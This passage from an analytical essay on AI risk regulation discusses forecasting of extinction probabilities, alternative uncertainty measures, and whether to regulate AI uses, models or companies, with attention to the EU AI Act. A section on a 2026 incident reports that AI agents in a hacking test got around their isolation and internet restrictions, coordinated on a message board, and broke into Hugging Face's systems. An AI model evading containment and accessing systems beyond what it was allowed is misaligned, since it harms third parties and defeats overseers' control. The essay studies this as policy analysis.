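The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates, and that people who are worried about AI are more likely to become forecasters or AI safety researchers. They say less about why estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction.

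Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends heavily on that view about the burden of proof. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. But if nobody can defend a probability of extinction, extinction is a case of Knightian uncertainty, and Sunstein's qualified defence of maximin might support a restriction. They reject restrictions because they believe that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger, which is itself a judgement about probability, though a comparison is often easier to defend than a percentage.

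### What forecasters reply

Forecasters answer that people who refuse to give numbers are still making estimates. Someone who calls a danger "negligible" has stated a probability in words, which others may interpret very differently. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 survey of arguments about AI risk, records the stricter claim that valid probabilities require past occurrences and known mechanisms. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle.

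People who give probabilities also commit themselves to responding to evidence in a particular way, so we can work out in advance which events would bring their estimates closer together. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic puts the chance that hackers using AI will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%, while the colleague puts it at 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe could rise a hundredfold, to 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. The colleague's can't rise above 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%, because she already expected the attack.

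Forecasters have had some successes. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. By 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling it out. But wars have many precedents, Russia's preparations were visible, and the forecasters soon learned whether they were right. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 has none of these advantages. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that the average Metaculus forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points.

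The forecasters' case is stronger for events that might come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Someone who has predicted these well probably understands the pace of AI progress, and that understanding matters for regulation even if it doesn't show whether people will keep control of the systems.

### A 250-fold disagreement

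In 2024 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute compared a group of people worried about AI with a group of sceptics. Lohn reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%.

A difference that large can change a decision. In the earlier example of a technology that might bring a gain of $100 billion or a loss of $1 trillion, the break-even probability of a loss was about 9%, so the worried group would ban the technology and the sceptics would allow it. Both groups would support a ban only if the possible loss were above $99.9 trillion, when even a 0.1% chance of it would outweigh the gain.

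The disagreement shows that at least one group's estimate is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that no good estimate exists. The study set out to compare people who disagreed, so their estimates were bound to differ, and one group may have judged the evidence better. The disagreement also doesn't show that the true probability lies between 0.1% and 25%, as it would under bounded uncertainty, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Agreement wouldn't prove much either. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters may copy the published medians, which would narrow the spread without adding evidence.

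*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay in an online forum, argues that such disagreements may never be resolved, even between perfectly rational people, if their theories of AI predict the same events up to the moment of catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Both believe that a year without disaster is 99% likely if AI will destroy humanity and certain if it won't. After ten years without disaster, the first person's estimate has fallen only to about 23%, and the second's to 0.09%. Some evidence may even move their estimates further apart. If a new model discovers many software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is escaping human control, and the other that the scare will lead to better regulation.

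The essay's mathematics assumes that rival theories fit the available evidence almost equally well, which may not remain true. As a remedy, the essay proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a warning sign, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether it should make them more or less worried. The forecasters recommend something similar. A regulator could use such a warning sign without accepting either side's estimate of the probability of extinction.

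### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn thinks that asking for one probability hides what an expert doesn't know. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You can say three different things about the next roll:

- At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two faces definitely have no star, so as many as four might have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
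- One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability as 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the three unseen faces. If you saw them, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of a catastrophe as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], whose parts add up to 1. *C* is certainty that it will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two experts who both say "25%" may then mean very different things:

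| Case | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| An expert who admits no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert who admits almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert has substantial evidence on both sides and thinks it mostly points to safety. The second has hardly any evidence, and the little she has happens to split one to three. A regulator should treat these answers differently. One good study might completely change the second expert's mind, so waiting for more information could be very useful.

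The triplets also show that the worried group and the sceptics might disagree less about the evidence for catastrophe than about its probability. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, because nobody asked them. From what they said, he expects their Beliefs did differ. The worried group was impressed that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

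If you had seen only one face of the die and it had a star, the triplet would be [1/6, 0, 5/6], and the formula for probability would give a star a probability of 1, even though you hadn't seen the other five faces. Because the formula leaves out what is unknown, it becomes less reliable as the unknown share grows.

Combining experts' answers is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If they count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it, one popular method gives about 4%. It divides their agreement that there will be a catastrophe, 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, by their total agreement either way, 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.71. Lohn acknowledges that different methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts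 to quantify the unknowable. Experts have also had more practice at estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility.

A high Plausibility could easily mislead a legislature. Lohn thinks that large figures might motivate stronger action, but even a made-up danger has a Plausibility of 1 if there is no evidence for or against it. Its Belief, however, is 0. Belief could therefore help regulators decide which threats are realistic enough to count, which is a problem in Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle. A regulator could require some positive evidence before taking expensive precautions, though she would still have to decide how much.

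An earlier forum post, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, proposed something similar, with separate percentages for true, false and Knightian uncertainty. It observes that a person who says "90%" may only mean that her reasoning points strongly to disaster, while listeners think she is predicting the future. One reply was that doubting one's reasoning doesn't necessarily lower the estimate. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that her reasoning is wrong, and would put the danger at 10% in that case, her overall estimate falls to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. But if she would still put the danger at 90% for other reasons, her overall estimate stays at 90%.

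### Dangers that nobody has listed

All these methods require someone to name the outcome first. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that frontier AI poses a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list all the catastrophes it might cause. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. Users of a general-purpose model keep finding new uses for it, the model interacts with other systems, and a very capable model might find ways of causing harm that its testers never considered. People also tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen.

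Insurers often represent catastrophic losses with a formula that makes the difficulty clear:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(t)

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen once every 50 years on average and cost an average of $50 billion each, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. But nobody can estimate how large the losses might be without some idea of what could go wrong.

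Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They want to move as many as possible out of the last group. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate how often it might happen and what it would cost. The agency would add the results to its estimate of the total risk, publish the story and write another. The US Treasury does part of this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta, an attack that has never happened.

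In their model, an analyst who ignores imagined catastrophes underestimates the expected loss. If underwriters expect a scenario once in 200 years at a cost of $400 billion, it adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of it herself would leave out an average of $1.5 billion a year (0.75 × $2 billion).

This result mainly shows that a total is lower when you leave something out, because the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate instead of the true risk. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero, although insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies partly because they can't price it. And it assumes that catastrophes happen independently, whereas a failure of the power grid could bring down transport and banking too. Carpenter and colleagues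 admit that real catastrophes may cluster, and that a hostile AI system might deliberately choose a kind of attack that nobody had imagined.

Vivid stories could also frighten people into excessive regulation. Carpenter and colleagues try to prevent this by separating the writers from the underwriters, who can give a dramatic scenario a very low probability. The safeguard works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the process could produce an unjustified ban.

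Imagining a catastrophe turns ignorance about it into Knightian uncertainty, where people know it could happen but can't give it a probability. Turning that uncertainty into risk also takes evidence, which an underwriter may not have. But a scenario may be useful without a probability, because it can show where somebody could intervene. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a poison but still needs a laboratory to make it, so a government could monitor laboratories as well as regulate the model.

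## Why application-specific rules fit general-purpose models badly, and the replies

Application-specific rules work best for AI systems that have only one application. Banks used to assess loan applicants with software that did nothing else, so lawmakers who worried about unfair lending knew what to regulate. Today a bank may use a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts and writes stories, and a rule about lending covers only a small part of what that model can do.

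### Training for one task or for none in particular

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers train the two kinds of system. To build a predictive system, a developer collects examples of one task together with the right answers. For loans, these might be 10,000 old applications with a record of whether each borrower repaid. The developer trains the model on 8,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. If the model predicts 1,700 of those correctly, its accuracy is 85%. An auditor with the same data can repeat the test and check whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group of borrowers.

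To build a generative language model, a developer hides words in ordinary text and trains the model to fill them in. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the examples, and the developer can use billions or trillions of them. As the model learns to fill the gaps in recipes, contracts and chemistry textbooks, it forms an internal representation of how words relate, which lets people use it for tasks that nobody trained it to do. A customer can adapt the model with written instructions or by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. The customer can do this without knowing how the developer built the model or telling the developer what it will be used for.

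A law about a predictive system can name the system's task. It can also cover many tasks, because predictive systems mostly help people make decisions about other people, so hiring, credit and tenant screening raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. Generative models have no such common purpose, and their problems vary with the use. A bedtime story may be unsuitable for children, a legal draft may cite cases that don't exist, and a computer program may contain a security flaw. A law that covers all these uses can name little besides technical properties, such as the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

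Auditors face a similar difficulty because no set of right answers covers everything a generative model might do. They instead test general abilities such as reasoning, but the scores may not reliably predict how well the model performs in a particular job after a customer has adapted it.

Application-specific rules are still useful. An employer can discriminate unlawfully by ranking job applicants with either a generative model or a predictive system, and the same hiring law can apply to both. The problems arise outside the uses that the law names.

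### What a list of uses leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that legislators will struggle to foresee the uses of frontier models, because future ones may make possible kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity that don't yet exist (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Regulating by a list of uses also divides responsibility for a danger that comes from a single source, the model. If a model can help someone write malicious software, so can the tutoring app and the customer service bot that run on it, unless each company adds a safeguard. Suppose 5,000 products use the model and each has a 99.9% chance of blocking such help. On average, five will fail, and a criminal needs to find only one of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 5,000 succeed is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A safeguard in the model would protect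 every product, though a flaw in it would expose them all.

Customers cannot control some of a model's dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model would probably develop a tendency to deceive people while the developer was training it, and that customers would seldom be able to detect or correct this. The customers might also be the victims, and regulating a business's use of a model would make little sense as a way to stop the model from defrauding that business.

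Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that application-specific rules, which people often favour because they expect them to be less burdensome, may burden far more people. Their example is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or a similar opportunity. Read literally, the bill might have required both documents from an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A judge might have rejected that reading, and a narrower definition of "decision" would have removed the problem, so the example doesn't show that application-specific rules have to be this burdensome.

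### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models caused harm while nobody was using them in a product. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and it didn't yet know whose AI was responsible.

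Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI was its own. The company had been measuring its models' hacking ability, and had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the most the models could do. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The company ran many copies of the models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet, but they got around both restrictions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that every OpenAI model to attempt them had failed. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that were stuck looked for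 solutions on other companies' computers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's. Neither the workarounds nor the break-in improved the agents' scores.

Rules about hiring or medicine would not cover tests of a model's hacking ability, so a legislature might call such testing an application and write a rule for it. But that rule would regulate how developers build and study their models, which people who want to regulate only the uses of AI hope to avoid.

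Many model-level rules would also have failed to cover the incident. A duty to test models before release, or to put safeguards in released models, wouldn't have applied to a prototype that OpenAI planned to keep to itself, and in this case the test was the source of the harm. To cover the incident, a model-level rule would have to apply from the start of training and address how securely the developer contains the model.

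OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent had used a message board and reached the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Independent evidence about those weeks is limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

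### Harm that depends on context

Compared with this incident, most AI harms are more like a bad decision in a hospital or an office, where a lot depends on details the developer can't see. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) describes a company that connects a language model to its maintenance manuals. If the manuals are out of date, the model may give advice that endangers workers. The developer could test the model for years without finding this fault, because it is in the customer's documents.

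Hacker and Holweg treat a model's output as the joint product of the developer and the customer who adapts it. They would have the developer test the original model under general conditions, and the customer test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. The developer would also keep an unaltered copy so that, after an accident, investigators could try to reproduce the harmful output with it. If they couldn't, the customer's changes would be the more likely cause.

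The attack on Hugging Face is also good evidence that context matters. OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the models that carried out the attack. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers instead.

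Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. One remedy is to give verified defenders fuller access, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that does this. This remedy depends on knowing who the user is and what she is doing, so a rule based only on the model could not provide it. Context matters much less when a model evades its developer's controls, because this is dangerous whatever the model is working on.

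### Guesses about capabilities

A model-level rule also has to specify which models it covers, often before anyone knows what they can do. Lawmakers have usually done this by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute is attractive because it is fairly easy to measure and strongly correlated with ability among models of the same type. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could once identify the companies making the most capable models by tracking their chips and energy, and could roughly predict how capable those models would be.

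The amount of computing used to train a model has become a less reliable predictor of its ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed the same month. Models of this type also do better with more time to work on a question, so their ability depends partly on how much computing power they use after training. A hundred small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below the compute threshold.

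A legislature could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This would be especially harmful while the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should usually regulate uses and consequences. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties only if three conditions hold:

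1. A technology-neutral rule would be impractical.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Wang and colleagues think catastrophic harm, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, may justify such a rule, because nobody can estimate its probability precisely and a remedy may come too late. They therefore disagree with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than their general recommendations suggest. Wang and colleagues consider all uses of generative AI, while Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the newest and gravest dangers of the most advanced systems.

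The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) objects that governments can regulate uses within their own borders, and already do, but would find it very hard to verify whether developers around the world were obeying limits on frontier models. But verification matters most for a rule that would put a country's developers at a disadvantage if other countries ignored it. A government can require its own developers to contain their experiments properly without checking whether other countries do the same.

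### Laws that already apply

Supporters of application-specific rules needn't leave everything else unregulated, because general laws already forbid much of the harm. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in September that the legal system for cyberattacks was already working well and mainly needed to be enforced and adapted for AI. His opinion deserves some weight because his company was the victim of the attack, but its business depends on the free exchange of models, which new rules might restrict.

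State officials have also turned to existing laws. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to run them in a flawed test environment (reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*).

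These laws are technology-neutral, so they can reach harm that occurs before a product exists, but it is less certain how well they fit. Laws against hacking generally concern people who mean to break into a computer, and OpenAI says that no human directed its agents to act as they did. Consumer protection law is an indirect way to regulate the containment of a research prototype that no consumer could buy. Lawsuits also follow harm rather than prevent it, which may be adequate for a limited theft of data but is too late for a catastrophe.

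### Defences at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of extinction as a guide to policy, make a broader case for defences outside the model in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society as people gradually found uses for them and reorganised their work. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, stresses the big gap between a model and a useful product. If that gap takes years to close, regulators have time to see what people do with a model and many places to intervene.

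Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails an employee to trick her into revealing a password. A safeguard in a model that helps write a persuasive email has little evidence of whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter can examine the sender and the links, and it works equally well if a person wrote the message. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be downstream of the model. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks of any origin.

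The Hugging Face incident partly supports them. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it three days before OpenAI's own security alert led it to investigate. But the agents had obtained private data by then, and few organisations have Hugging Face's expertise in AI. Hugging Face also had to defend itself only because OpenAI had failed to contain its models, and better containment would have protected every possible target.

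Their argument depends on AI spreading slowly enough for defenders to adapt. But an agent that can attack other companies' computers during a test can do harm before anyone turns it into a product. Email filters and secure servers would be useful even if AI turns out to be less normal than they expect, so their argument supports better defences more strongly than it supports doing without rules for developers. A review in the legal journal Jotwell also notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

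### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose "entity-based regulation", which would mainly target the company that develops frontier AI, and they compare it to bank regulation. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks, because their products change constantly and depend on how the company tests, monitors and secures them.

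The proposal's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to do so this year. Its requirements could apply to dangers that don't come from the properties of any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the computers on which safety depends. The company could also have to report regularly any dangerous abilities it had found in models it was training, storing or selling. Regulators wouldn't need to decide how much a developer can alter a model before it counts as a new one, which is a difficulty for rules that apply at each release.

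Such a law would have covered OpenAI in July 2026 whether or not it planned to release the prototype. It might have required the team that noticed the unauthorised internet access in May to tell senior managers or a regulator. Whether that would have prevented the attack would depend on the exact requirement and on how people responded to the report. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the requirements open. They mention possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspection of nuclear power plants, and admit that they may disagree about which is best.

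A company that spends $1.5 billion could try to escape the law by splitting the spending between two subsidiaries, so that each reports $750 million and stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. This reply seems adequate.

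They have more trouble with dangerous models from smaller companies. Spending is a proxy too, and it works only while dangerous abilities are expensive to develop. If a firm could build a model that helps with biological weapons for $50 million, the law would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. They recommend investing heavily in resilience, and maintain that the largest developers would still need separate rules because the most advanced systems would pose additional dangers.

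The campaign group ARI objects that the duties companies have faced so far are too weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no American law, existing or proposed, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that the three leading developers have all retreated from or worked around their own commitments. A legislature could meet this objection by imposing stricter duties on the same companies, but someone would have to write them. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that its rules would be stifling.

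### One dangerous ability under three rules

Consider an invented frontier model that can help people make poisonous chemicals. Its developer sells access to companies that use it in a drug-research tool and a tutoring app. A legislature is considering three rules:

- An application-specific rule would make providers of AI for drug research check their customers' identities and test the tool's safety advice.
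- A model-level rule would make developers test general-purpose models for help with chemical weapons before release, and block such help.
- A company rule would make developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI secure all their models, including unreleased ones, and assess the dangers of using them together.

| Event | Application-specific rule | Model-level rule | Company rule |
|---|---|---|---|
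| A terrorist seeks help through the drug-research tool | May catch it through the identity check | Catches it if the safeguard recognises the request | Misses it |
| A terrorist seeks help through the tutoring app | Misses it | Catches it if the safeguard recognises the request | Misses it |
| The drug-research tool gives a chemist dangerous storage advice by mistake | Catches it if testing finds the error | Misses it | Misses it |
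| An employee misuses an unreleased version that has no safeguards | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if security is good |
| A small firm releases a specialised chemistry model that cost $20 million | Covers it only in drug-research tools | Misses it | Misses it |

The model-level rule does the most against terrorists here, because it protects both products. But it may also stop a hospital toxicologist from getting information she needs to treat a patient, as commercial safeguards stopped Hugging Face from analysing an attack. A terrorist might also divide the work into questions that each look harmless. An identity check would help the toxicologist, and a provider that records each customer's questions has a better chance of noticing the pattern.

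The company rule would require a developer to consider how its models could be used together, which testing each model separately might miss. In an example adapted from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer removes dangerous chemical knowledge from its most capable agent but also has a much weaker model that retains it. Each might pass a test by itself, but together they could plan and carry out work that neither could do alone. If the two models belonged to different companies, none of the three rules would require anyone to consider the combination.

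A government can also regulate things other than the model, as in the poison scenario in *Dark Speculation*. Wang and colleagues call the steps from intention to attack a risk chain, and advise regulators to identify the hardest steps and then ask whether AI makes them easier. Restrictions on buying dangerous ingredients apply whichever model gave the advice, including the small firm's. They could therefore catch some of what all three rules miss, unless a model provides a way to make the poison from unrestricted ingredients.

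## How current AI laws combine the forms and allow for revision

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, contains both rules for specific applications and rules for models. The European Commission had planned only the first kind. In its draft of April 2021, it assumed that companies built each AI system for a purpose, such as marking exams or helping the police, and based their duties on how dangerous that purpose was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The same model could suggest a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software, so it belonged to several of the draft's risk categories at once.

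Legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. In *Adaptive Regulation*, the legal scholar Schrepel argues that a generous interpretation could not have fixed the draft, and that the EU could redesign the law in time only because it hadn't yet adopted it. General wording therefore has limits. A broad definition of an AI system could easily cover ChatGPT, but the duties would still have depended on a single purpose that the model didn't have.

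### The list of high-risk uses

Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act never defines high risk in general. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device, or if it is used for a purpose listed in an annex, such as hiring, education, credit or policing.

A company can usually tell from the list whether the rules cover its system, but the duties are much less definite. For example, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". European standards bodies are writing technical standards that explain what such phrases require, and a company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law.

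The standards weren't ready in time, so the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amended text also extends the Act's support for small firms to slightly larger ones, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

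The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, so the EU took only about eight months to amend a major statute. But legislators couldn't learn from experience with the duties they postponed, because no company had had to follow them yet. The delay also shows a drawback of putting a principle in a statute and leaving others to supply the detail. If the detail is late, either companies must guess what the principle requires, or the duty is postponed and people go without protection they were supposed to have by then.

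The Commission can add uses to the list through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. Parliament or the member governments can block the act. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already in the annex, so the Commission could add a new kind of hiring software, but adding a new area would require a new law.

### Models with systemic risk

The newer layer applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the AI Act, systemic risk includes actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

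This definition would be very hard to apply by itself, so legislators added a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. In doing so, the Commission considers factors such as the model's training data, its autonomy and whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it.

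According to Carey, about 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025. The number should rise quickly, because Carey cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models has been growing at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that only the largest models reach at first will by then also cover models trained with one sixty-fourth of the leaders' computing power.

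The Commission must therefore amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. To choose between raising and lowering it, the Commission must decide whether the category is meant for the most advanced models of the day or for any model with certain abilities.

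It has less freedom to change what the rules apply to. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that legislators fixed the focus on models in the statute and didn't let regulators target companies instead. As a result, a company that modifies an existing model often can't tell whether it has created a new one with its own duties.

### What the Code of Practice adds

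Article 55 of the Act states the main duties for these models as principles. The text, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Developers must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but the Act sets no pass mark for these tests.

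Much of the missing content comes from a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with developers, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. This gives developers a strong reason to sign.

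The Code sets out detailed procedures. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of completing it. The developer must also submit a report on each model before release, review the framework at least once a year, and give enough independent evaluators free access to each model's most advanced versions.

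The Code is much less detailed about how much danger is acceptable. Each developer must divide risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models haven't yet reached, and explain which tiers it will accept. It must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous if it passes 60% of tests of serious hacking. If poor testing might hide 10 percentage points of ability, and customers' tools might later add another 10, the developer should act once the score reaches 40%. The Code helps explain the 20-point margin, but the developer chooses the 60% limit itself.

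This arrangement resembles Schuett and colleagues' plan to start with principles and add detail as people learn. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how closely officials will question developers' choices. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

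### Carey's criticism

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the EU turned uncertainty about AI into legal uncertainty. In Carey's view, legislators didn't know what general-purpose models might do, so they used the term "systemic risk" and left officials, experts and developers to work out which dangers it covers. Carey wants these models regulated, but thinks this category only gives the appearance of a decision.

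One difficulty is that the law depends on science that may change. Carey cites EU rules on fishing nets, which legislators designed to let small fish escape. Experts later questioned whether catching the largest fish was wise, because it could weaken the breeding stock. The fishing rules had a clear scientific theory behind them, but there is no comparable theory of, for instance, how general-purpose models will affect democracy, so officials must also decide which experts to believe.

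Carey also objects that the computing threshold gives no certainty about the future, since it is based on past models and the Commission may change it. This seems too harsh, because a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which makes the threshold one of the more predictable parts of the law. Its weakness is that it determines who has duties but not which dangers they must prevent. A model trained with less computing might still be dangerous if somebody connected it to a power station.

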